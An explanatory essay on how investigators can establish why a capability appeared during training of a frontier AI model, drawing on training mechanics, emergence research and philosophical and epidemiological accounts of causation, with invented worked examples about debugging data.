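# Explaining why a capability appeared during the training of a frontier AI model

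## What it means to ask why a capability appeared

Frontier AI models are the largest and most capable AI models of their day. To make one, developers choose the structure of a network, gather data and set up a procedure that adjusts the network to the data, then test the result to find out what it can do. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, describes the abilities of a new model as "discovered, not designed". In this field, a capability is something a model can do when someone prompts or equips it properly, whether or not it usually does it. Examples include adding three-digit numbers and finding an exploitable flaw in a piece of software. Explaining why a capability appeared means identifying what in the model's training caused it and giving evidence for that claim.

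### How a training run works

A modern AI model is a neural network, made of layers of simple processing units joined by connections. Each connection has a strength, called a weight, and large models have billions of weights. Training adjusts these weights, and a training run is one execution of that process, from the starting values, which are typically random, to the finished model.

At each step in training a language model, the training program feeds in text, and the model outputs a probability for every token (a word or part of a word) that might come next. The program then computes the loss, a measure of error, as the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that did come next. For example, suppose the text is "I like my coffee with cream and", a phrase from Trott's *How a model got its weights* (2026), and the next token is "sugar". If the model gave "sugar"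 a probability of 0.5, the loss on that token is about 0.7; if it gave 0.01, the loss is about 4.6. The program averages the loss over many examples and calculates the gradient, which shows how a small change to each weight would raise or lower the loss. It then moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. A training run repeats this gradient update many thousands of times, without anyone deciding what a particular weight is for.

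The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes how developers train a model in stages. Pretraining repeats the cycle above on billions or trillions of examples, for weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and produces a base model. Supervised fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller set of chosen examples, such as a large collection of radiological images. In reinforcement learning, the model produces outputs, a reward signal scores them, and the updates make high-scoring outputs more likely. The score can come from human preferences or, in mathematics and coding, from an automatic check that the answer is right. Everything after pretraining is called post-training. According to the same report, capability gains since January 2025 have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation when the model is used, so an investigator can't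 assume that the cause of a new capability lies in pretraining.

Few developers publish a whole training run. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents one by the Allen Institute for AI, for a model with 32 billion weights. Pretraining covered about 5.5 trillion tokens, followed by a shorter stage on mathematics, code and question answering, and then 100 billion tokens of training for long documents. These three stages took about 47 days on a cluster of 1,024 chips, and post-training took another nine. The team puts the cost at $2.75 million, while a leading system now costs hundreds of millions to develop. The team ran the mathematics-and-code stage twice in parallel and merged the results, and it repeated each post-training stage several times to compare settings. To explain where the finished model got its abilities, we therefore have to cover people's choices among runs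 as well as what happened inside one.

During training, developers save copies of the model's weights, known as checkpoints. Trott argues that the final checkpoint shows what a model can do but almost nothing about how it got there, and that psychologists who study language also study infants for this reason. He describes work by Tyler Chang and co-authors on small models of about 124 million weights. Early on, the models' predictions resembled plain word frequencies, most closely around step 1,000. They then came to resemble the statistics of two-word sequences, followed by sequences of three, four and five words. The average loss would have hidden this order because it combines all these changes into one number. Checkpoints from the end of each post-training stage can likewise show how a model changed along the way. *Represented but misread* (2026) compared six open base models with their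 post-trained versions, but could follow the change stage by stage in only three, because developers had released the intermediate checkpoints only for those.

A training run also depends on chance. A number called the seed fixes its random choices, such as the starting weights and the order of the data. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) retrained five sizes of Pythia, an open model family, with nine new seeds each, keeping the code, data and settings the same and saving 154 checkpoints over the 143,000 steps of each run. By the end, models of the same size that differed only in seed agreed moderately in their answers to multiple-choice questions, at about 0.5 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

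### What a model can do and what it tends to do

A propensity is how often a model does something without anyone pushing it to. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes what a system can do, its capabilities, from what it tends to do, its propensities. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a system that assigns staff to tasks. It may be very good at finding the most productive assignment and still favour people of a certain age. Its allocations are then unfair or wasteful, although it can find the best ones whenever age plays no part.

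They also give the distinction a mathematical form. More skill at assigning staff never hurts, so the chance of success on a task only rises with capability $\theta$:

$$P(\text{success}) = \sigma(a(\theta - b)), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

Here $b$ is the difficulty of the task and $a$ sets how steeply the chance rises. A leaning, by contrast, can do harm in both directions, towards the young or towards the old. With $\theta$ now standing for a propensity, Romero-Alvarado and colleagues multiply a rising curve by a falling one:

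$$P(\text{success}) \propto \sigma(a(\theta - b_l))\,\sigma(a(b_u - \theta))$$

Success is likely only while the propensity lies between a lower limit $b_l$ and an upper limit $b_u$.

Explaining why a capability appeared requires distinguishing a model's ability to do something from its tendency to do it. Suppose a model starts writing working attack code after reinforcement learning. The training may have given it a new ability, or it may only have made the model more likely to use an ability it already had from pretraining. These changes have different explanations, and either could make the behaviour more frequent. A model that doesn't show the behaviour may still be capable of it. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) distinguishes competence, which is having a capability, from performance, which is successfully showing it.

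### Emergence during training and emergence with size

The word "emergence" comes from the study of complex systems, where it describes wholes that are hard to understand from their parts, such as ant colonies. CSET points out that every ability of a neural network is emergent in this general sense, so the word doesn't distinguish one ability from another. AI researchers mostly use it more narrowly, for the abrupt appearance of a capability, but this narrower use still covers two different things.

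Emergence as training proceeds is like a child who wobbles on a bicycle for weeks and then, one afternoon, rides it. Emergence as models grow is like comparing children of different heights on the same full-sized bicycle, where only those above a certain height can reach the pedals.

The better-known definition of emergence is based on model size. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't. The standard example is three-digit addition. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) reports that a model with 6 billion weights got 1% of such sums right, one with 13 billion got 8%, and one with 175 billion got 80%. Some researchers argue that such jumps result from how the tests are scored.

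For emergence within a run, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, offer an exact definition. Give the model a text $x$ whose correct next token is $y^*$, and write $p_t(y \mid x)$ for the probability that the model at training step $t$ gives to token $y$. The point of emergence is the earliest step at which the correct token is the model's top choice:

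$$t^* = \min\{\,t : \arg\max_y\, p_t(y \mid x) = y^*\,\}$$

They applied this to ten seeds at each of five sizes of Pythia, with a task that required the model to continue a repeated sequence. At the two largest sizes, 160 and 410 million weights, all ten models learned the task. Some smaller models never did, depending on the seed, and larger models tended to learn it earlier. So when a capability looks absent below a certain size, small models may still acquire it late, or only with some seeds. These models are tiny by current standards and the test covers only a single next token, so we can only guess how far the pattern extends to frontier models.

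Krakauer and colleagues find that some researchers use "emergent" more loosely, for any ability the model wasn't explicitly trained for, and the survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) notes that the word is also used for anything that develops implicitly during pretraining. In all of these uses, calling a capability emergent reports when it appeared, at what model size, or that nobody aimed for it, but doesn't explain why it appeared.

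### Why this output, and why this model

People confuse two questions about AI: why a finished model gave a particular output to a particular input, and why training produced a model able to give that output. The same distinction applies to a driver who stops at a crossing because the light is red. Explaining how she became someone who stops at red lights requires looking at her lessons, her driving test and perhaps a fine.

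In *Position*, a paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning, Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) argue that the field mostly answers the question about outputs. When a finished model misbehaves, developers add fine-tuning or filters, a habit Biderman and colleagues call "fix it in post", after the film-makers' phrase. One of their cases is OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2, which drew mostly white men for prompts such as "CEO". OpenAI responded by adding words like "Black" or "female" to users' prompts without telling them, which left the bias in the model unchanged.

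They are less critical of interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, but object that most of it describes the computations of one finished model without examining why those computations developed. Studying only the finished model can mislead. Neurons that respond to only one class of output once seemed promising for understanding how networks operate. Later work found that these neurons hurt performance, and a study of the training process then explained them as leftovers from its early phase.

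Biderman and colleagues propose three tests of whether researchers are coming to understand training:

- **Predicting** means forecasting a property of a model before the run ends, and ideally before it begins. This already works for the loss. Formulas fitted to earlier runs, known as scaling laws, forecast it reasonably well from model size and computing budget, and laboratories use the forecasts to catch a run that is going wrong.
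- **Intervening** means noticing that a run is heading somewhere bad and redirecting it in time, for instance by changing the data before the model has memorised private text.
- **Designing** means fixing the desired properties in advance and building a procedure that reliably produces them. Even simple properties defeat this. Suppose a developer wants an image model to draw women in each profession as often as US labour statistics record them there. Matching the training data to those rates is not enough, and no known training method does the job.

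They think passing these tests is necessary to show understanding but not sufficient, because a person could fit a curve to past runs, or search through enough recipes, and get the right result without knowing why it works.

This is a position paper, and its verdict on the field comes from reading work in four research areas, not from counting publications. It also describes opposing views. Some opponents think networks are too complex, or training too random, for any theory. Biderman and colleagues reply that genetics and thermodynamics handle random processes with statistics, and that scaling laws already predict something useful. That seems right, but scaling laws predict the loss, which is an average over everything a model does, and a single capability is harder to predict. Other opponents say that safety work can't wait for theory, and Biderman and colleagues concede that quick fixes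 are often necessary.

Explaining one capability in one run is a narrower task than building a science of training, and the run may already be over, but the same tests apply. Anyone who names a cause is predicting that training would have gone differently without it, with other conditions held fixed, and other people can try to check that prediction.

### Who needs the answer, and what stands in the way

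A developer who asks during a training run is deciding what to do next. If a checkpoint is unexpectedly good at hacking, for example, the team must choose whether to continue, change the data or the rewards, or stop. It needs an answer quickly, can act on a rough one, and has the data and logs to hand. An auditor usually starts from somebody else's explanation, such as Anthropic's statement about where the cyber skills of its model Claude Mythos Preview came from, and has to judge whether the evidence supports it. The auditor needs access to that evidence more than a quick answer. A regulator who asks after an incident is looking back at a model already in use, and needs to know whether the cause lay in one developer's choices or in a training recipe that other developers share. If the recipe is shared, correcting one model will not be enough.

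All three run into opacity, which is anything that keeps an investigator from seeing a cause. One source is the model's complexity, which hampers the developer as much as anyone. Krakauer and colleagues quote Anthropic's researchers as saying that only "an overwhelmingly large causal graph" can faithfully describe a model's mechanisms. Another is missing records, since nobody can study a checkpoint that was not saved or a reward that was not logged. The third is withheld access, which hampers only outsiders. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that the public and policymakers know little about how most advanced models are developed, and that developers have incentives not to share this information, though it acknowledges that protecting trade secrets sometimes requires secrecy.

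An investigator first sets the standard of proof by deciding whether the account must name conditions that together guaranteed the capability or only a factor that contributed to it. The investigator then confirms that the capability is new and dates its appearance, because if the model had it all along, there is nothing to explain. The next steps are to find what changed inside the model and to trace that change to the training data or to the rewards used in reinforcement learning. Repeating some of the training tests whether the same training process would produce the capability again. There will still be things that the developer and outside auditors cannot see, which limits how much anyone can claim. The written account has to state those limits plainly enough for others to hold its author to them.

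## Choosing the standard: contributing, necessary and sufficient causes

When a developer says that some training data caused a capability, they may mean that the model would have lacked the capability without the data, that the data were enough to produce it, or only that the data helped. Evidence for one of these claims may not support the others. Philosophers, epidemiologists and lawyers have already defined these senses of "cause", and one invented example is enough to compare their definitions.

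Suppose a developer adds debugging transcripts to its training data, each showing a programmer reading an error message and repairing the code. The finished model can repair broken programs, which the previous model could not do, and the developer wants to know whether the transcripts caused the new skill.

### Would the model have learned it anyway?

The obvious test is to imagine the same run without the transcripts. If the model would then have lacked the skill, the skill depends counterfactually on the transcripts. David Hume described causes partly in these terms, and David Lewis later gave the idea an exact meaning. Lewis compares possible worlds, which are complete ways things could have gone. The skill depends on the transcripts if some world with neither is more similar to the actual world than any world with the skill but no transcripts.

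To construct the closest world for a training run, a developer would keep the code, seed and settings and remove the transcripts, but would have to choose between training on less text and filling the gap with other text. The model might lose the skill in one case and keep it in the other, so anyone making a counterfactual claim about data should state what, if anything, would have replaced it.

Lawyers know this as the but-for test. *Causation* (Wright and Puppe, 2024) describes it as dominant in modern philosophy, law and economics, and argues that it is inadequate. In the debugging example, suppose the team had planned an extra round of reinforcement learning in case pretraining didn't produce the skill. Pretraining succeeded, so the extra round never ran. Without the transcripts, the extra round would have taught the model the skill, so the transcripts fail the but-for test even though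 the model learned the skill from them. Or suppose instead that the training data also contained forum threads with the same repairs, and either source would have been enough. Removing either source alone would not have prevented the skill, so the test counts neither as a cause.

### Causes as parts of a sufficient set

Mackie's *Causes and Conditions* (1965) starts with a house fire that investigators blame on a short circuit. The short circuit was an indispensable part of a set of conditions that together were sufficient for the fire. It wasn't sufficient alone, because the fire also required inflammable material nearby and no sprinkler in the right place. It also wasn't necessary for a fire, since an overturned oil stove could have set the house alight. Mackie called such a factor an INUS condition, short for "insufficient but necessary part of a condition which is itself unnecessary but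 sufficient".

In the debugging example, let $A$ be the transcripts and $P$ the skill. Let $X$ be whatever else the transcripts needed, such as a large enough model and the absence of a filter that strips out error messages. Let $Y$ cover every other route to the skill. Then $A$ is an INUS condition of $P$ if, for some $X$ and $Y$,

$$P \iff (A \wedge X) \vee Y$$

and neither $A$ nor $X$ is sufficient alone. To say that $A$ caused $P$ on a particular occasion, Mackie adds that $A$ and $X$ were present and that no rival sufficient set was.

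This rules out the reinforcement learning that never ran, because it was a possible route but not a completed one. The transcripts therefore count as the cause. Mackie discusses a crime with the same structure, committed by two gang members whose boss would otherwise have sent someone else. Philosophers call this preemption. *Mackie Remixed* (2007) argues that the INUS account handles preemption best, although it proposes a dramatic revision to solve the account's other problems.

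The forum threads are harder to handle on Mackie's account. He discusses a similar case, in which lightning strikes a barn full of straw just as a tramp throws a burning cigarette butt into it. Each event completes a set of conditions sufficient for a fire, so neither meets his criteria for being the cause. He thought this matched ordinary speech, in which we would hesitate to call either one the cause.

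The legal scholar Richard Wright developed an alternative test in *Causation in Tort Law* (1985), building on Mackie and on the legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré. *The Utility of the NESS Test of Factual Causation in Scots Law* describes a cause as a necessary element in a sufficient set, or NESS. To apply the test to the transcripts, we leave out the forum threads and list a set of conditions that were actually present: the transcripts, a large enough model and the absence of a filter. That set is sufficient, but not without the transcripts, so the transcripts are a cause. By the same reasoning, so are the threads. Fumerton and Kress (2001) report in *Causation and the Law* that most scholars consider Wright's analysis an improvement on Hart and Honoré's.

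If a model was trained on 10,000 transcripts, and any 6,000 of them but no fewer would have taught the skill, removing a single transcript makes no difference, so none of them passes the but-for test. Under NESS, every transcript is a cause, because each belongs to some set of exactly 6,000 that would not teach the skill without it. Both results are correct by definition, but neither helps much in deciding what to delete. It makes more sense to ask about the transcripts as a group, so investigators usually need to define a family of data before asking about its effects.

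Epidemiologists reached a similar structure while working on a different problem, which is that most causes of disease don't produce it in everyone. Kenneth Rothman proposed the sufficient-component cause model in 1976, and *The Continuing Need for the Sufficient Cause Model Today* (VanderWeele, 2017) reviews what the field has learned from it. In this model, a sufficient cause is a minimal set of conditions that inevitably produces the outcome, and each condition in the set is a component cause. For example, smoking doesn't give everyone lung cancer, because only some people are susceptible through their genes or earlier experience (Rothman and Greenland, 2005, *Causation and Causal Inference in Epidemiology*). Susceptibility is therefore another component of the sets that contain smoking.

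In Rothman and Greenland's account, the strength of a component cause depends on how common the other causes it needs are. Suppose the transcripts work only in models that can read long inputs. They will look like a powerful cause at a laboratory where nine runs in ten produce such models and a weak one where only one run in ten does, though they work the same way at both. A claim that some data "explain 60% of" a skill therefore depends partly on the other runs in the comparison.

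### Putting numbers on necessity and sufficiency

In an invented example, researchers test the effect of the transcripts by training 40 small models with the same recipe but different seeds. They choose 20 at random to receive the transcripts. Of those 20, 15 acquire the debugging skill, compared with 3 of the 20 trained without the transcripts.

Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, a paper that dates from 2000, define two quantities for this kind of problem. Write $x$ for receiving the data and $x'$ for not receiving it, $y$ for acquiring the skill and $y'$ for not acquiring it. $Y_x$ stands for the outcome a run would have if it received the data, and $Y_{x'}$ for the outcome if it did not. The probability of necessity, PN, and the probability of sufficiency, PS, are then

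$$PN = P(Y_{x'} = \text{false} \mid x, y), \qquad PS = P(Y_x = \text{true} \mid x', y')$$

PN concerns a run that had the data and acquired the skill, and gives the probability that it would not have acquired the skill otherwise. PS concerns a run that had neither, and gives the probability that the data would have produced the skill. Nobody can observe both outcomes for the same run, so estimating either quantity takes assumptions. If the researchers assigned the data at random, and if the data never prevent the skill, the formulas become

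$$PN = \frac{P(y \mid x) - P(y \mid x')}{P(y \mid x)} = \frac{0.75 - 0.15}{0.75} = 0.80$$

$$PS = \frac{P(y \mid x) - P(y \mid x')}{1 - P(y \mid x')} = \frac{0.75 - 0.15}{0.85} \approx 0.71$$

It is easier to see where these numbers come from by sorting 20 typical runs according to how they would respond:

| Type of run | Number in 20 | With the data | Without the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needs the data | 12 | skill | no skill |
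| Learns either way | 3 | skill | skill |
| Never learns | 5 | no skill | no skill |

With the data, 15 runs acquire the skill, and 12 of those would not have acquired it without the data, so PN is 12/15. Without the data, 17 runs lack the skill, and 12 of those would have acquired it with the data, so PS is 12/17. A developer explaining a skill that has already appeared needs PN. A regulator asking what the same data would do in someone else's training run is closer to needing PS.

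The assumption that data never prevent a skill may fail here. Transcripts take up space in training, and the text they displaced might have taught some runs to debug. *Semiparametric Efficient Inference for the Probability of Necessary and Sufficient Causation* (2024) cautions that the assumptions needed to calculate exact values may not hold in practice. If we drop our assumption, Tian and Pearl's formulas still bound PN between 0.80 and 1 and PS between 0.71 and 0.88.

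Random assignment matters even more, because developers don't choose training data at random. Tian and Pearl give the example of an invented lawsuit over a patient who took a drug and died. In a randomised trial, 16 in 1,000 patients die with the drug and 14 in 1,000 without it, so the simple formula gives a PN of only 0.125. But among patients who decide for themselves, 2 in 1,000 users die and 28 in 1,000 non-users do. Combining the two sets of figures gives a PN of 1, meaning that everyone who chose the drug and died would have lived without it. Terminally ill patients had avoided the drug, so its users were unlike the average patient in the trial. A developer that gives transcripts only to runs it already expects to code well has the same problem, because an experiment on random runs may not accurately describe the run the developer chose. Tian and Pearl also show that a record of past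 runs alone puts no limits on PN.

Forty runs is also a small sample. Even if the assumptions hold, a standard approximation gives 95% intervals of roughly 0.41 to 0.93 for PN and 0.36 to 0.87 for PS. *General sample size analysis for probabilities of causation* (2026) addresses how many observations such estimates need. This uncertainty could change the outcome of a legal case. Courts have often assigned responsibility when exposure more than doubles a risk. With no confounding, that puts PN above one half, or "more probable than not". Here the transcripts multiply the rate by five, but the interval for PN still includes values below one half.

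Both probabilities represent training as a single step from cause to effect. Tian and Pearl acknowledge that these measures are too crude for processes with several stages, where the route from cause to effect matters. Neither probability distinguishes transcripts that taught debugging directly from transcripts that taught the model to read error messages, an ability that later reinforcement learning turned into debugging.

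### Three things "sufficient" can mean

An INUS or NESS account assumes that a sufficient set exists but doesn't have to list it. Under the sufficient-cause requirement, an acceptable account must name a sufficient cause. People who agree on that wording can still disagree about what would satisfy it.

**Recipe reading.** The complete recipe, run again, reproduces the capability. For a deterministic run this follows from how training works. Write $w_t$ for the weights at step $t$, $d_t$ for the data used at that step and $r_t$ for the random numbers. The update is then a fixed rule:

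$$w_{t+1} = U(w_t, d_t, r_t)$$

Applying the rule repeatedly from the starting weights always gives the same final weights, and therefore the same capabilities. So if a developer has recorded the code, the data in order, the seed and anything else that affects the arithmetic, it has a sufficient cause of the debugging skill before it has investigated debugging.

This sufficient cause, the full training recipe, explains little because it fits every other fact about the model equally well. If the model can repair Python but not Fortran, the same recipe accounts for both facts. The recipe also contains trillions of words that had nothing to do with debugging, so it isn't minimal in Mackie's or Rothman's sense. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, describe explanations as compressions that help someone understand, and a full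 recipe compresses nothing. It is still worth having because rerunning it would show whether the records are complete, and researchers can't vary one factor at a time without knowing the others.

**Guarantee reading.** A few named factors guarantee the capability, given a stated background. For example, "Any model of this design with at least 7 billion weights that trains on at least a billion tokens of transcripts learns to debug." This is a substantial claim, and a single failure within the stated background refutes it. The invented experiment refutes the simpler claim that transcripts guarantee the skill under the shared recipe, because five runs included transcripts and still failed. The researchers would have to find what separated those five from the other fifteen. If the transcripts arrived too late in the failed runs, adding "before the halfway point" might restore the guarantee.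 If only the seed differed, specifying a successful seed would restore the guarantee for that seed alone, and the explanation would come closer to listing the complete recipe. Researchers who experiment on training data sometimes use "sufficient" in this conditional way, with the rest of the training setup as the background.

**Threshold reading.** The named factors raise the probability of the capability above a stated level. With the transcripts, the probability is 75%, which is above a level of 70% but below one of 90%. The account must show that the factors raised the probability as well as that it is high, because if 95% of runs learned to debug anyway, any irrelevant factor would come with a 95% success rate. It is also hard to establish that the probability exceeds the level. From 15 successes in 20 runs, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 51% to 91%. Showing with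 95% confidence that a rate exceeds 95% takes 59 successes in a row. At Olmo 3's cost of $2.75 million, 59 runs would cost about $162 million.

A rule that only requires naming a sufficient cause is therefore very easy to satisfy on the recipe reading and may be impossible to satisfy on the guarantee reading. Whoever writes the rule should specify which reading applies and, if it uses a threshold, what the threshold is.

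### The case for requiring a sufficient cause

The argument for the requirement can be laid out in four premises:

1. Whenever a capability appears, there is a sufficient reason why it appeared.
2. Explaining its appearance means saying why this happened and not otherwise.
3. Anything less than a sufficient cause leaves open that the capability might not have appeared, so it doesn't say why this happened and not otherwise.
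4. Developers and regulators need an explanation of that kind to prevent a recurrence or to assign blame.

If all four hold, an account that names only a contributing cause is incomplete, and nobody should base prevention or blame on it. The invented experiment shows why this conclusion is appealing. Someone who says a run learned to debug because of the transcripts has named a factor that was also present in five runs that didn't learn to.

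The claim that every capability has a sufficient reason is an instance of the principle of sufficient reason, which holds that nothing is the case without a reason, cause or ground. Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz, who named the principle, wrote that every fact has a sufficient reason why it is "thus and not otherwise", but added in the same passage that we usually can't know these reasons. Since a reason can exist without any investigator being able to name it, the principle supports the belief that a sufficient reason exists but doesn't show that an account has failed if it doesn't identify one.

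The principle itself is disputed. Hume objected that we can conceive of a thing beginning to exist without a cause, and that no contradiction follows. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Principle of Sufficient Reason* (2010) reports that attempts to prove it have mostly failed. In one of his arguments, Leibniz claimed that anything that exists has all of its necessary conditions in place, and that once they are all in place it must exist, so together they are its sufficient reason. This begs the question, since someone who rejects the principle will deny that all the necessary conditions add up to a sufficient one. Investigators can make the same mistake by listing everything a capability needed and concluding that these things together guaranteed it. If chance plays a part, every necessary condition could be present and the capability still not appear.

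The principle is easier to defend as a rule of inquiry. The eighteenth-century physicist and philosopher Émilie du Châtelet pointed out that she could be sure her room was as she had left it only because things don't rearrange themselves for no reason. An engineer who finds that a model has gained a skill overnight reasons the same way when she searches the logs for a cause. Fatema Amijee has recently argued that people trying to explain facts must assume the principle until they discover a fact with no explanation. That seems right as advice to keep looking. But if a finished report had to satisfy the principle, honest investigators who ran out of records or money would fail, and others would be tempted to overstate what they found. The mathematician Leonhard Euler complained about people who used the principle to declare things impossible when they merely didn't know the causes. An investigator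 who writes "we found no other cause, so it must have been the transcripts" comes close to doing the same.

The premise about prevention is the weakest of the four. Someone can prevent a house fire by removing one indispensable part of the set of conditions that would start it, without knowing the rest. In the invented case, leaving out the transcripts would cut the share of runs that learn to debug from 75% to 15%, even if nobody knew why the transcripts failed in five runs. Knowing one sufficient cause wouldn't prevent the remaining 15% either, because those runs learn by another route. To prevent the skill reliably, developers would have to remove a factor that every route shares. Mackie's example of such a factor is the yellow fever virus, which doesn't make everyone ill, though nobody gets the disease without it. Sufficient causes are more useful for warning people. If a few ordinary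 ingredients guarantee a dangerous skill, other developers who use them should expect it.

Blame doesn't require a sufficient cause either. Under the NESS test, a person's act only has to be a necessary element of a set of conditions that is sufficient for the outcome, and much of that set may be nobody's fault. For example, we can blame an arsonist for a fire even though a match does nothing without oxygen and something to burn.

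### Chance, endless conditions and rival causes

There may be no sufficient cause to name, because training involves chance, as the Pythia models retrained with new seeds showed. If a run repeats exactly, the seed is one of the conditions that guarantee the result, and what looks like chance is only our ignorance of it. Tian and Pearl treat probabilities this way, as uncertainty about fixed but unknown conditions, except in quantum mechanics. But nobody can use a guarantee that depends on the seed, because no one knows why that seed helped. If small differences in the hardware's arithmetic can also change the result, then even the recorded recipe doesn't guarantee the skill, and only the threshold reading is left.

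Mackie's account also has this problem. His definition assumes that some condition, however complicated, is both necessary and sufficient for the result, and he acknowledges in a footnote that this is equivalent to assuming that the event had a sufficient reason. Someone who thinks training is irreducibly random should therefore prefer probabilities to INUS conditions.

Another objection is that the list of conditions never ends. The transcripts taught debugging only because, among other things, the data centre kept its power supply. Bertrand Russell worried that a cause sufficient by itself for its effect would have to include the whole environment. Mackie answers with the causal field, the range of cases within which we are looking for a difference. If the field is "completed training runs of this design", power cuts fall outside it, so the explanation doesn't have to mention the power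 supply. The answer works, but only by replacing unconditional sufficiency with the guarantee reading. An account that relies on it has to state its field, because a factor built into the field can't also be named as a cause.

The requirement is too easy to satisfy when several sufficient sets are present at once. Suppose again that transcripts and forum threads would each have taught the skill. A developer could meet the requirement by naming the transcripts as a sufficient cause within the field, even though a model trained without them would still have learned the skill from the forum threads. Defenders of the requirement can best reply by asking for every sufficient set that was present, which an investigator could find by applying the NESS test to each source in turn. This improves the account but takes more work, because the team has to search for causes it doesn't yet suspect.

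Mackie also argued more generally against demanding the full set. We can know that one factor contributed without knowing what it combined with, and he thought most causal knowledge has gaps like this. For example, we know that eating sweets causes tooth decay, although some people have resistant teeth and nobody can list everything that makes the difference. Causal claims with gaps are also the ones that modest evidence can support. This is especially relevant to frontier models, where the evidence may be a handful of partial reruns.

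### Compared with what?

Part of the dispute disappears once the question includes a comparison. Mackie borrows the philosopher Michael Scriven's example of a man with skin cancer. If we ask why he developed it now rather than earlier, the answer may be a dose of radiation. But if we ask why he developed it when other men exposed to the same radiation did not, radiation can't be the answer. Scriven called the cases on the other side of the comparison the contrast class, and philosophers now call explanations of this form contrastive.

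The debugging skill gives rise to at least three such questions, and each needs different evidence:

- Why can this model debug when the developer's previous model could not? The transcripts are a good answer if little else changed, and the team needs to compare the two recipes.
- Why did this run learn to debug when others with the same transcripts did not? The transcripts are no answer here. The team needs sibling runs, and may find that only the seed or the order of the data differed.
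- Why did the skill appear at step 60,000 and not at step 20,000? Here the team needs saved checkpoints and a record of what the model trained on between them.

This weakens the premise that only a sufficient cause can explain why something happened "and not otherwise". Once someone specifies the "otherwise", a factor that differs between the two cases can be a complete answer. A defender of the requirement might respond that the factor makes the difference only because everything else stayed the same, so it is sufficient given that background. That is true in a deterministic run. If two runs differ only in the transcripts, and only the run with them learns to debug, then the transcripts guaranteed the skill given the rest of that recipe. The contrastive answer and the guarantee reading are then equivalent. The remaining dispute is over how wide a range of backgrounds the guarantee must cover,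 because other developers learn very little from a guarantee for one seed and one recipe.

### What counts as a mechanistic explanation

All of these standards could be met without looking inside the model. A perfect experiment on the transcripts would establish that they cause debugging and leave open how. Ayonrinde and Jaburi set a different kind of standard, for mechanistic interpretability, the branch of interpretability that tries to work out the algorithms inside a network. They ask for explanations that meet four criteria:

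- **Model-level**: they concern the neural network itself, apart from any prompting method or software tools around it.
- **Ontic**: they refer to things that are really there in the network, as opposed to fictions that merely help people predict it.
- **Causal-mechanistic**: they follow the process step by step from cause to effect, with no unexplained gaps.
- **Falsifiable**: some possible observation would show them to be wrong.

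Ayonrinde and Jaburi contrast causal-mechanistic explanation with three alternatives, each of which can be applied to capabilities. A statistical explanation cites something that changes the probability of the outcome, as hot weather does for ice cream sales. An example is "models with more code in their training data debug better". An explanation by purpose would be that the model debugs because its developer rewarded working programs, much as one might say the heart exists to pump blood. An explanation by general law would appeal to a rule such as "larger models make fewer errors". Any of these might be true and useful, but none describes the steps by which the model came to repair a program.

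They also distinguish two ways an explanation can match a model. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it predicts the same outputs. It is explanatorily faithful if its intermediate steps also match the model's, so that the values it gives for each layer are close to the layer's actual activity on the inputs being explained. For example, a model might repair a missing bracket by counting the opening and closing brackets, or by recalling a similar program from training. Both explanations could predict the same repairs on a thousand test programs, and we would have to examine the model's internal activity to tell which is right. The answer also affects which training data we identify as the cause, because recall would depend on particular documents, while the model could have learned to count from almost any code.

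How exact such a match should be depends on its purpose. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that someone who wants to steer a model roughly can accept a coarser explanation than someone who has to guarantee its safety. They also argue that investigators start with theoretical assumptions, for instance when they use a tool for finding features that assumes only a few are active at a time. The approach relies on what they call explanatory optimism, the conjecture that people can understand all or most of what matters to a model's behaviour. They offer no argument for this conjecture, and if models depend on concepts that no human can grasp, people will not be able to understand some causes, however good the records are.

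Their criteria apply to the workings of a trained network, so explaining where the debugging skill came from would require a second causal chain, from the data and rewards to the changes in the weights. Capability tests usually measure a whole system, including its prompts and tools, so some of what looks like a new capability may not be in the network. If the debugging score rose because someone gave the model a program for running code, the transcripts may not have contributed to the increase.

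## Confirming that the capability is new and dating its appearance

Suppose the developer that added debugging transcripts reports that its new model repairs 70% of the broken programs in a test, while its previous model repaired 10%. Someone has to find out what improved before asking whether the transcripts caused it. The previous model might have done much better with the new model's prompt and tools. The new model might have seen the test programs during training. The test might count nearly correct repairs as failures, which would make steady progress look like a jump.

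Researchers have proposed causes too early in the past. On Word in Context, a test of whether a model understands how a word is being used, GPT-3 did no better than chance with one worked example in its prompt, even at its largest size, 175 billion weights. Its developers suggested that its architecture or training objective might be the cause. Wei and colleagues recount that Google's PaLM later beat chance at 540 billion weights without the changes GPT-3's developers had proposed. The developers had tried to explain why models of that design failed the test when the evidence showed only that models up to a certain size did.

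### Could the earlier model already do it?

CSET warns that tests can generally show the presence of a capability but not its absence. One reason is that people keep finding better ways to draw abilities out of trained models. Chain-of-thought prompting, which asks the model to think step by step, can make a model much better at mathematics without changing its weights. An old model's low score may therefore be due to old prompting methods, a problem known as under-elicitation.

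The remedy is to test both models in both setups. In the invented case, the results might be:

| | Plain prompt | Prompt plus a tool for running code |
|---|---|---|
| Previous model | 10% | 45% |
| New model | 15% | 70% |

The reported rise from 10% to 70% compares the old model with the plain prompt to the new model with the tool. The new model scores 25 percentage points higher than the old one when both have the tool, but only 5 points higher when both have the plain prompt. So training produced less than half of the reported rise, and may have done so mainly by improving the model's use of the tool.

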